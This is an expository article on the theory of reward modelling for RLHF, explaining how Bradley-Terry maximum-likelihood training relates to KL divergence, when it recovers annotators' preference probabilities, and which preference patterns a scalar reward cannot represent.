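# Does maximum-likelihood preference learning recover the preference distribution?

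## Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is training language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers show people two responses to the same request, record which one each person chooses, and fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. The reward model takes a request and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people tend to choose. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

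The usual way to fit a reward model is by maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, among those the model can express. By a standard argument, this method learns exactly how often people would choose one response over another, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Whether that is right depends on a few assumptions, most of them about the data.

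### How a data point comes about

Each data point consists of a prompt (the text the language model responds to), two responses, and a label that marks the response an annotator chose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. One summary mentions that he will cycle there and is a bit nervous, while another mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. An annotator reads the post and picks the better summary, which gives a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) of the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

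Two processes produce the triple. A person or program chooses which two responses to compare, and then an annotator picks one of them. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, write the distribution of the data as the probability of proposing a pair times the probability of each choice given that pair. Researchers control the proposal and want to learn about the choice.

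The responses that people compare come from different sources. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from their current language model, its initial version, the human-written reference summaries and various baselines. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which both responses come from one language model, after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time to speed up collection. Each ranking of K responses yielded K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it caused the reward model to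 overfit, that is, to learn chance patterns in the sample. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in training.

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project did so 73% of the time. A label is therefore better thought of as a random draw than as a fact about the two responses. The preference probability p(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ for the prompt x, taken over annotators and the noise in their judgements. If every pair had the same preference probability and two labelers chose independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that annotators choose the more popular response about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

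The preference distribution is the collection of preference probabilities for every prompt and pair of responses. Each probability is like the bias of a separate coin, so despite the name, the collection is not a distribution over responses.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the comparison distribution as how often each prompt and unordered pair of responses is shown to annotators, whatever the outcome. Suppose a dataset consists of 100 comparisons for one prompt: 60 between responses A and B, of which A won 45, and 40 between B and C. The comparison distribution puts weight 0.6 on the pair A and B, 0.4 on B and C, and zero on A and C. The observed frequency with which annotators prefer A to B is 45/60, or 0.75. Annotators would also prefer A to C with some definite frequency, but the dataset doesn't record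 it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

No dataset measures every pair many times, so the standard method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the probabilities of different pairs. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026). In its original form, each competitor has a positive strength, and one competitor beats another with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

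Writing each strength as the exponential of a score removes the need to keep it positive. For language models the score belongs to a response in the context of its prompt, and its usual name is the reward, R(x, y). The model then reads

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp R(x, y) / [exp R(x, y) + exp R(x, y′)] = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the reward gap R(x, y) − R(x, y′) enters. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula also runs backwards: the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

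Suppose an annotator's impression of each response is its reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response that makes the better impression. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choices obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real annotators may not choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

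In sports, the statistician estimates a single strength for each player from that player's games. A reward model instead computes the reward from the text of the prompt and the response, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, lets it predict preferences between responses that no annotator has seen.

Because only gaps enter the formula, rewards have no natural zero. If three responses to one prompt have rewards 2, 1 and 0, adding 100 to each leaves every gap, and so every preference probability, unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function f(x) of the prompt alone, and they show that equivalent reward functions produce the same preference distribution. So if an essay gets a reward of 5 under one prompt and a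 recipe gets 3 under another, we can't tell from the rewards which is the better response. The scale of the rewards does affect the preference probabilities, since doubling all rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the corresponding probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

### The loss, and what the reward model is for

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, explains. Write r(x, y) for this number, to keep it apart from the true reward R, if there is one. For each triple in the data the training loss is

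−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and if it is 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. This procedure is logistic regression on reward differences.

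The average training loss over a finite dataset estimates the population loss, which is the expected loss on a triple drawn from the true distribution. For any fixed reward function, the average training loss approaches the population loss as the dataset grows.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the constant, and developers choose it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the reference summaries had an average reward of 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with labeler-written answers. Such a shift adds the same constant for every prompt, so it does not change the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's, which the loss also leaves undetermined.

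People cannot judge every response that a language model produces during training, so the reward model scores the responses instead, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original language model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the optimal language model. The sizes of the gaps between rewards do affect it, so the preference probabilities matter as well as the ranking. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a reward model that ranks all responses correctly but exaggerates the gaps will push the language model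 further than the annotators' choices warrant.

### Three things "recovery" can mean

People who write that training "recovers the preference distribution" may have any of three achievements in mind.

In the most literal sense, recovering the preference distribution means that for any prompt x and any two responses y and y′, the fitted probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) equals the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. This does not require the rewards to mean anything beyond the predictions they produce.

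A more ambitious aim is to recover the reward. This assumes that a true reward R lies behind the choices, and even then R can be recovered only up to a constant for each prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best possible scoring function is the true reward, again up to this constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the general problem, in which several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is used for. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which annotators compare sequences of states of an environment. The choice probabilities for all pairs of sequences determine the total return of each sequence up to a constant, though not necessarily the reward at every step.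 The total return is enough to work out the best behaviour. Reward models for text mostly score a whole response at once, so the reward of a response corresponds to the total return in this example.

The remaining aim is to find the implicit response distribution, which is computed by exponentiating the rewards for a prompt and scaling the results to sum to 1. If three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. This is a distribution over responses, but Dumoulin and colleagues call it the annotator's "implicit preference distribution", which causes some confusion. They suppose that an annotator has such a distribution and chooses between two responses in proportion to their shares, which is the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that if every pair has a positive probability of comparison, the loss reaches its minimum when exp r is proportional to the annotator's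 distribution. They also tested this on simulated data, where the responses were numbers between −10 and 10 and the annotator's distribution had two humps. A small neural network learned rewards from 32,768 comparisons, and the distribution computed from those rewards reproduced both humps.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats this aim as the whole purpose of training. It assumes there is an ideal language model whose response probabilities, raised to some power γ, govern the annotators' choices, and it studies how quickly various training methods approach that model. This approach also requires the assumption that annotators' choices reveal how often a good language model should give each response. That assumption may fail, because someone who prefers one joke to another three times out of four may not want to hear them in a three-to-one ratio.

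If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons cover all pairs, the three aims are mathematically equivalent. The log-odds of the preference probabilities equal the differences in reward, which determine the reward up to a constant, and exponentiating the reward gives the implicit response distribution. If the model fails, preference probabilities still exist because annotators still choose each response with some frequency, but there may be no true reward to recover and therefore no response distribution to derive from it. The main question is therefore whether the learned model matches the preference probabilities.

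### The consistency claim

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. For reward models, the claim is that, under the assumptions below, the fitted probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) converges to the preference probability p(y ≻ y′ | x) as the number of comparisons grows. This is because minimising the expected negative log-likelihood also minimises a KL divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from true ones and is zero only when they agree. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some reward function reproduces the preference probabilities, any global minimiser of the population loss matches them on almost every pair that the comparison distribution contains. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states that when a single Bradley-Terry model generates the data, the maximum-likelihood reward also converges to the true one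 as the number of comparisons for each pair goes to infinity.

The assumptions are these:

- Some reward function reproduces all the preference probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The reward model can express such a function, in which case the preferences are realisable.
- The comparison distribution covers the pairs whose preference probabilities one wants to know.
- The labels are independent draws from one fixed set of preference probabilities, and the choice of which responses to compare does not depend on their rewards, a condition that Fang and colleagues find implicit in the usual statistical analyses.
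- The number of comparisons grows without limit.
- Training finds the global minimum of the loss.

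## Why maximising likelihood minimises a KL divergence

The consistency claim depends on an identity that links the training loss to a KL divergence. The identity holds however annotators choose between responses, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. A single pair of responses is enough to show how it works.

### One pair of responses

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7, and the reward model predicts 0.6. If ten comparisons split 7 to 3 in favour of A, the likelihood of the labels under this prediction is 0.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 0.00179. A prediction of 0.7 gives about 0.00222, and no other prediction gives a higher likelihood for this split.

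The training loss uses the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which doesn't change which prediction comes out best, because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the logarithm is monotonic. The expected loss for this pair is

−0.7 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.4 = 0.6325.

Most of this loss is unavoidable. A model that predicted exactly 0.7 would still have an expected loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.6109, because it could not know which annotators would dissent. This number is the entropy of the label. The remaining 0.0216 is the KL divergence from the true probability to the predicted one. (The unit of all three numbers is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

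For any true probability p and prediction q, the split comes from adding and subtracting the same term, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p):

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

= [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

= H(p) + KL(p || q).

The entropy H(p) does not contain q. So when training changes the prediction, the loss and the KL divergence move by the same amount.

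The KL divergence also measures how fast the likelihood of a wrong prediction falls, relative to that of the correct one, as data accumulate. In the ten comparisons above, the likelihood under 0.6 is 0.81 times the likelihood under 0.7, and 0.81 is exp(−10 × 0.0216). With the same 70/30 split, the ratio is about 0.12 for a hundred comparisons and about 4 in 10 billion for a thousand.

To see that the KL divergence is never negative, recall that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Applying this to q/p and to (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives

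−KL(p || q) ≤ p(q/p − 1) + (1 − p)((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1) = (q − p) + (p − q) = 0,

and equality holds only if q = p. The expected loss for a pair therefore has a unique minimum at the true preference probability.

Calculus gives the same result and shows how training reaches it. Pukdee and colleagues differentiate the expected loss with respect to the reward gap a and get σ(a) − p, the predicted probability minus the true one. If the true probability is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.6, the reward gap is 0.41 and the slope is −0.1, so gradient descent widens the gap until it reaches 0.85, the log-odds of 0.7. The second derivative, σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), is always positive, so there is no other minimum. This holds for the reward gap of one pair and does not carry over to the millions of parameters of a neural network.

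### The identity for a whole dataset

A dataset contains many prompts and pairs, and training averages the loss over all of them. Write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that a triple has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. Write q(y ≻ y′ | x) for the model's prediction σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). By definition the population loss is

L(r) = −Σ P(x, y, y′) log q(y ≻ y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all triples. Each pair of distinct responses occurs twice in this sum, once with y as the winner and once with y′. Putting the two terms together gives a sum over unordered pairs:

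L(r) = −Σ [P(x, y, y′) log q(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(x, y′, y) log(1 − q(y ≻ y′ | x))].

Now let c(x, {y, y′}) = P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) be the comparison distribution. The preference probability p(y ≻ y′ | x) is the share of those comparisons that y wins, so P(x, y, y′) = c · p and P(x, y′, y) = c · (1 − p). Substituting, and leaving out the arguments, gives

L(r) = Σ c · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

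The bracket is the expected loss for one pair, which splits as before. Hence

L(r) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p || q),

with both averages taken over the comparison distribution. The first average depends on the annotators and on which pairs they saw. Only the second depends on the reward function.

This is the decomposition theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, except that their version has two extra constants because a language model sometimes produces the same text twice. When the two responses are identical, every reward function predicts 0.5 and the loss is log 2, so these comparisons add a fixed amount to the expected loss. The KL term is multiplied by the share of comparisons in which the responses differ. Their proof covers finite sets of prompts and responses, and replacing sums with integrals extends it to the continuous case. Dumoulin and colleagues reach the same result by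 taking the expected loss over annotators' choices for each proposed pair and dropping the entropy, which doesn't depend on the reward model's parameters.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) calls the general equivalence relatively well known and states it for the observed data. The algebra is the same when observed frequencies replace the true preference probabilities, so the average training loss equals the entropy of the observed labels plus the average KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the predictions. The observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by sampling error.

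The order of the arguments in a KL divergence matters. Suppose annotators (p) choose B one time in twenty, and the model (q) gives that choice a probability of one in a million. Then KL(p || q) is about 0.49 nats, while KL(q || p) is only 0.05. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p || q), so it heavily penalises near-certain predictions that annotators sometimes contradict. The two divergences have the same minimiser if the model can match the annotators exactly, but generally different ones if it can't.

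### Why the loss never reaches zero

The population loss cannot be lower than the average entropy. A pair's entropy is zero only if annotators are unanimous, and it rises to 0.056 nats at a preference probability of 0.99, 0.325 at 0.9, and 0.693 when annotators split evenly.

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of the floor. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.84 if all pairs are equally hard, and a floor of about 0.45 nats. The agreement rate would be the same if labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the other 55%, but the floor would then be 0.38 nats. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with this agreement rate gives a floor between these two values. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats, so for comparisons like these, even a perfect reward model would have more than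 half that loss.

We therefore can't tell from the loss alone how close a reward model is to the preference distribution. A loss of 0.6 may be nearly perfect on contentious pairs and poor on easy ones. In the example with p = 0.7, always predicting 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.0823. Predicting 0.6 instead removes about three quarters of that divergence but lowers the total loss by only 9%, from 0.6931 to 0.6325. To separate the divergence from the entropy, researchers need to estimate the entropy, which they can do by asking several annotators about the same pair.

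Accuracy has a ceiling for the same reason. If A is preferred with probability 0.7, a model that predicts this probability exactly will pick A, and its choice will differ from 30% of the labels.

The floor applies to the expected loss on new labels, and the training loss on a finite dataset can fall below it. If each pair has only one label, the observed frequencies are all 0 or 1 and have zero entropy, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can drive the training loss towards zero by memorising the labels.

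### When the minimum recovers the preferences

The average KL divergence is zero only if the predicted and true probabilities agree on every pair in the comparison distribution, except possibly on a set of pairs with total probability zero. The exception matters when responses vary continuously. For example, if responses are random numbers between 0 and 1, any particular pair has probability zero, so a wrong prediction for that pair alone doesn't affect the loss.

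The recovery corollary of Pukdee and colleagues now follows. Suppose some reward function in the model class reproduces the preference probabilities. Its KL term is zero, so its loss equals the entropy floor, the lowest possible loss. Any other global minimiser must have the same loss, so its KL term is also zero and it matches the annotators on almost every compared pair. Two trained reward models with different parameters could both satisfy this condition, as long as they made the same predictions on those pairs.

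Pukdee and colleagues' proof of the corollary requires the model class to contain a matching reward function. One version of the corollary is worded as though such a function only had to exist, but a later corollary states the full requirement. For example, if annotators' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards depend on factual accuracy, a model that scores only response length cannot reproduce those choices, however many comparisons it learns from.

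A set of rewards that fits every pair may not exist, even though each pair on its own has a reward gap that fits it perfectly, because one set of rewards must produce all the gaps. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each. Each of those gaps is 0.847, so the gap between A and C must be 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.845. If annotators prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no rewards match all three pairs, and training can only approximate the three probabilities.

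*Mind the Gap* measures this conflict between pairs with the minimisability gap. This is the lowest loss that a single reward function can achieve over all pairs, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable when each pair can use its own function from the class. For the logistic loss, the gap is zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true reward is in the class, because a single function then fits every pair.

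In the realisable case, the comparison distribution has little influence on the result. Each pair's KL divergence is zero at the minimum, so giving a pair more or less positive weight doesn't move the minimum. A developer who shows annotators one pair ten times as often as another will get the same preference probabilities as one who shows both equally often. If nobody compares a pair, however, the identity constrains the prediction for it only through the other pairs.

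### Fitting the labels or fitting the triples

Reward models learn only which response wins. One could instead model the whole triple (x, y, y′), including how often each prompt and pair of responses occurs, and then compute preference probabilities from that model. Pukdee and colleagues call this the generative objective and the usual Bradley-Terry loss the discriminative one. Under a generative model P̂, the preference probability is P̂(x, y, y′) / (P̂(x, y, y′) + P̂(x, y′, y)).

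Maximum likelihood for the generative model also minimises a KL divergence, this time between the true and fitted distributions of triples. By the chain rule for KL divergences, this splits into two parts:

KL(triples) = KL(comparison distributions) + average of KL(p || q).

In the earlier dataset, 60% of comparisons are between A and B and 40% are between B and C. A generative model that assigned each pair a probability of 0.5 would have an extra loss of 0.020 nats, about as much as from predicting 0.6 when the preference probability is 0.7. A reward model has no such loss because it doesn't predict which pairs occur.

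*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence to connect maximising likelihood with minimising a KL divergence. Its annotators compare pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's behaviour over time. Each pair and its preference label form a triple. The chain rule splits the divergence between the true and predicted distributions of triples into one part for the pairs and another for the labels given the pairs. If both distributions use the true distribution of pairs, the first part is zero. The second part is the amount by which the population loss exceeds its floor, so this amount equals the full KL divergence between the two distributions of triples.

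Both objectives recover the preference probabilities when their model classes contain the true distribution, but they can give different results otherwise. A generative model with limited capacity may lose some accuracy on preferences to better model which prompts and responses occur. For language this is a large task, because it means modelling the text itself. A model trained with the discriminative loss uses all of its capacity to predict the labels.

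### Reading the reward as a log-probability

The theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues, which says that the optimal reward is the logarithm of the annotator's implicit response distribution plus a constant, takes one more step. Call this distribution π*, so that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward log π*. If every pair has a positive probability of comparison, zero KL divergence means that

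σ(r(A) − r(B)) = σ(log π*(A) − log π*(B))

for all A and B. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the reward gaps on the two sides are equal. Rearranging, r(A) − log π*(A) = r(B) − log π*(B). Since A and B were arbitrary, this difference is the same for every response, and exp r is proportional to π*.

In their toy experiment with 32,768 simulated comparisons between numbers, the two humps of the annotator's distribution were bell curves. One had weight 2/5, centre −2.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and the other had weight 3/5, centre 2.5 and standard deviation 1. The team drew the pairs uniformly at random and trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units for 8,192 steps. They compared the two distributions, and also plotted the rewards against the logarithm of the annotator's distribution. The two curves in that plot differed by a constant offset, as the theorem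 predicts. Comparing the rewards with the logarithm is a harder test than comparing the distributions, because exponentiating hides errors in the rewards of very improbable responses.

The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the experiment confirms that training can find the minimum but doesn't show whether people choose this way. The problem was also easy because the comparisons densely covered a one-dimensional interval, whereas a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10²²⁴ texts of 50 tokens. Dumoulin and colleagues caution that their theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, and that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach a global minimum even if one exists.

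It is also hard to treat the implicit response distribution as something the annotator really has, because the preference probabilities determine it only once we assume a rule for how the annotator turns a distribution into choices. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. When it chose between sentences in proportion to their probabilities, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to those of at least 30 with probability 0.97, although it was trained only on long ones. This happened because a sentence's probability is a product with one factor per token, so long sentences have low probabilities. When the researchers corrected for length by raising each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens, the figure fell to 0.05. The same distribution thus produced opposite preferences under the two rules.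 Someone who saw only the choices would infer different response distributions depending on the rule they assumed, even if they knew the preference probabilities exactly.

### What a nearly minimal loss implies

Training never reaches the minimum exactly, but a small excess loss guarantees that the predicted preference probabilities are close to the true ones on average. For a choice between two outcomes, Pinsker's inequality gives KL(p || q) ≥ 2(p − q)². In the example with 0.7 and 0.6, it limits the error to √(0.0216/2), or 0.104, and the actual error is 0.1. If the population loss is 0.001 nats above the entropy floor, the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities is at most 0.022.

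The excess of 0.001 is an average over the comparison distribution, and the error on rare pairs can be much larger. A pair that makes up one comparison in a thousand could account for the whole excess by itself, with a KL divergence of 1 nat. The reward model might then predict a probability of 0.035 where annotators are evenly split, and match the annotators on every other pair.

When annotators are almost evenly split, a model can rank two responses the wrong way round even though its probabilities are nearly right. If the preference probability is 0.51, a model with the wrong ranking can have a KL divergence as low as 0.0002. If it is 0.7, the divergence is at least 0.0823. *Mind the Gap* proves that a loss close to the best a model class can achieve may guarantee nothing about the ranking. The proof uses two nearly synonymous responses on which annotators are unanimous, and a class of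 reward functions that all give them almost the same reward. If the two rewards can differ by at most 0.01, the best function in the class has a loss of 0.688. A function that gives both responses a reward of zero has a loss of 0.693, and it gets the ranking wrong because the paper counts a tie as a preference for the response the annotators rejected. However, unanimous annotators have an entropy of zero, so the lowest possible loss is zero and every function in this class is far above it. The example shows what can go wrong when the class cannot match the annotators, so it doesn't contradict the recovery corollary.

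Rewards are harder to recover than probabilities because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Mistaking a preference probability of 0.50 for 0.51 changes the reward gap by 0.04, but mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes it by 0.70. The KL divergence is also larger in the second case, at 0.0039 compared with 0.0002, but not by enough to keep the reward error small. The table shows how far a reward model can overestimate the gap for a pair whose KL divergence is 0.001.

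| True preference probability | True reward gap | Predicted probability | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.522 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.913 | 0.15 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.986 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.9998 | 1.84 |

To turn a small loss into a guarantee about rewards, theorists therefore limit the size of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −B and B, so no gap exceeds 2B. The second derivative of the loss is then at least σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). In the realisable case, they bound the mean squared error of the reward gaps by the excess loss times 2/[σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B))]. For B = 1 this factor is 19, so an excess loss of 0.001 gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.14. For B = 5 the factor is about 44,000, and the same excess loss gives a bound of 6.6, which is hardly informative. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses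 the same kind of assumption, and clips the reward gaps to a fixed range before fitting them.

In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues tested a favourable case, where the true rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the trained network had the same architecture as the network that generated them. After training on 131,072 triples, the average error of the predicted probabilities was 0.028 and the root-mean-square error of the rewards was 0.098.

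*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) proves that, if the set of responses is finite and fixed, then for any tolerance ε there is a positive number c(ε) such that the scores are within ε of the true ones whenever the KL divergence summed over all pairs is below c(ε). But c(ε) can be tiny if some preferences are close to unanimous, as the last row of the table suggests.

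The KL divergence goes to infinity as the model's predicted probability approaches zero for a preference that annotators sometimes express. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore uses a truncated version, which caps the logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probability. The paper proves that a neural network can learn to predict preference probabilities accurately by this measure, under smoothness conditions on the true reward.

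The effect of errors near certainty depends on how developers use the reward model. If they use it only to pick the better of two responses, the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 doesn't affect the choice. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). An error of 0.70 in a reward gap doubles the odds of one response against the other if β is 1, and multiplies them by about 1,100 if β is 0.1.

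## Which preferences a scalar reward can represent

The recovery corollary requires the model class to contain a reward function that reproduces the annotators' preference probabilities. A larger network can represent more reward functions, but the Bradley-Terry formula still converts the rewards into probabilities, and it can produce only certain combinations of them.

### The network and the formula

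The simplest reward models keep a language model's internal features fixed and train only a linear layer on top. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, for some sets of responses, such a model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers it. The same weights determine every response's reward, so the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get the unanimous pair wrong. This can't happen if each response's reward can be set independently. Developers usually train the whole network, which brings them closer to that case, but Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the theorem to richer classes of reward functions.

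Now suppose the network is large enough to assign any reward to each response. The rewards for K responses to one prompt have K − 1 independent gaps between them, but the responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own preference probability. With two responses, there is one gap and one probability, so some reward gap always fits. With ten, 9 independent gaps must fit 45 probabilities.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes this geometrically. The log-odds of all the pairs form a vector with K(K − 1)/2 entries, and the vectors that rewards can produce form a flat subspace of K − 1 dimensions. For three responses, this is a plane in three-dimensional space, and a point picked at random from the space will almost never lie on it. Real preferences aren't random and may lie close to the plane, but using a larger network doesn't bring them any closer.

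### The cycle condition

To find the equation of the plane, write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model this equals r(A) − r(B), so going round a triangle of responses gives

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever the rewards are.

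Conversely, if the log-odds around every triangle sum to zero, a scalar reward can represent the preferences. We can give A a reward of 0 and every other response y the reward ℓ(y, A). These rewards fit every pair that includes A by construction. For any other pair, the triangle through y, y′ and A gives ℓ(y, y′) = ℓ(y, A) − ℓ(y′, A), which is the difference of their rewards. So it is enough to check the triangles that contain A. With ten responses there are 36 of these triangles, which equals the 45 probabilities minus the 9 gaps.

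Annotators rarely compare every pair, so there may be few triangles to check. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a general version of the triangle condition for data in which a chain of compared pairs links any two responses. Rewards that fit the compared pairs exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, however long. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, the data contain no triangle, but the four log-odds must still sum to zero. If the comparisons contain no cycle, rewards can fit any probabilities. The theorem requires all probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a unanimous preference would need an infinite reward gap.

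The condition is easier to use with odds than with log-odds, because sums become products. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.8, both odds are 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 16 to 1, a probability of 0.941. If the observed probability for A over C is also 0.8, the log-odds around the triangle sum to 1.39 instead of 0, and no scalar reward fits exactly, as in the earlier example with three probabilities of 0.7.

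Most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the preferences contain no cycle and a reward model could easily reproduce the ranking. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the strengths of the preferences, measured in log-odds, to add up, so moderate preferences for A over B and for B over C imply a strong preference for A over C.

Two of the probabilities determine the third, so errors in those two carry over to it. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that small errors can have a large effect when preferences are nearly unanimous. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.99 and B to C with probability 0.02, the formula gives 0.67 for A over C. If training puts the first probability at 0.98, the prediction drops to 0.50.

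### Orderly preferences that no score fits

Psychologists and statisticians use consistency conditions weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges them in a hierarchy where each condition implies the ones below it. Under all of them, the responses have a true order. The table shows what each condition implies if that order is A, B, C and annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7.

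| Condition | Probability of preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 0.903 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| No condition | anything from 0 to 1 |

The triangle with three probabilities of 0.8 satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity. It is a small case of noisy sorting, in which annotators order every pair correctly with the same probability, however far apart the two items are. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that no model with a single score per item and a smooth curve can represent noisy sorting, except when every choice is a coin toss. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve therefore doesn't help. Equal probabilities would require equal gaps between scores,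 but the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so all three can be equal only if they are zero.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars that shows where such preferences might come from. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and car 1 is also the most comfortable, followed by cars 2, 3 and 4. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. The example has the following probabilities:

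- car 1 over car 2: 6/8
- car 3 over car 4: 5/8
- car 1 over car 3: 7/8
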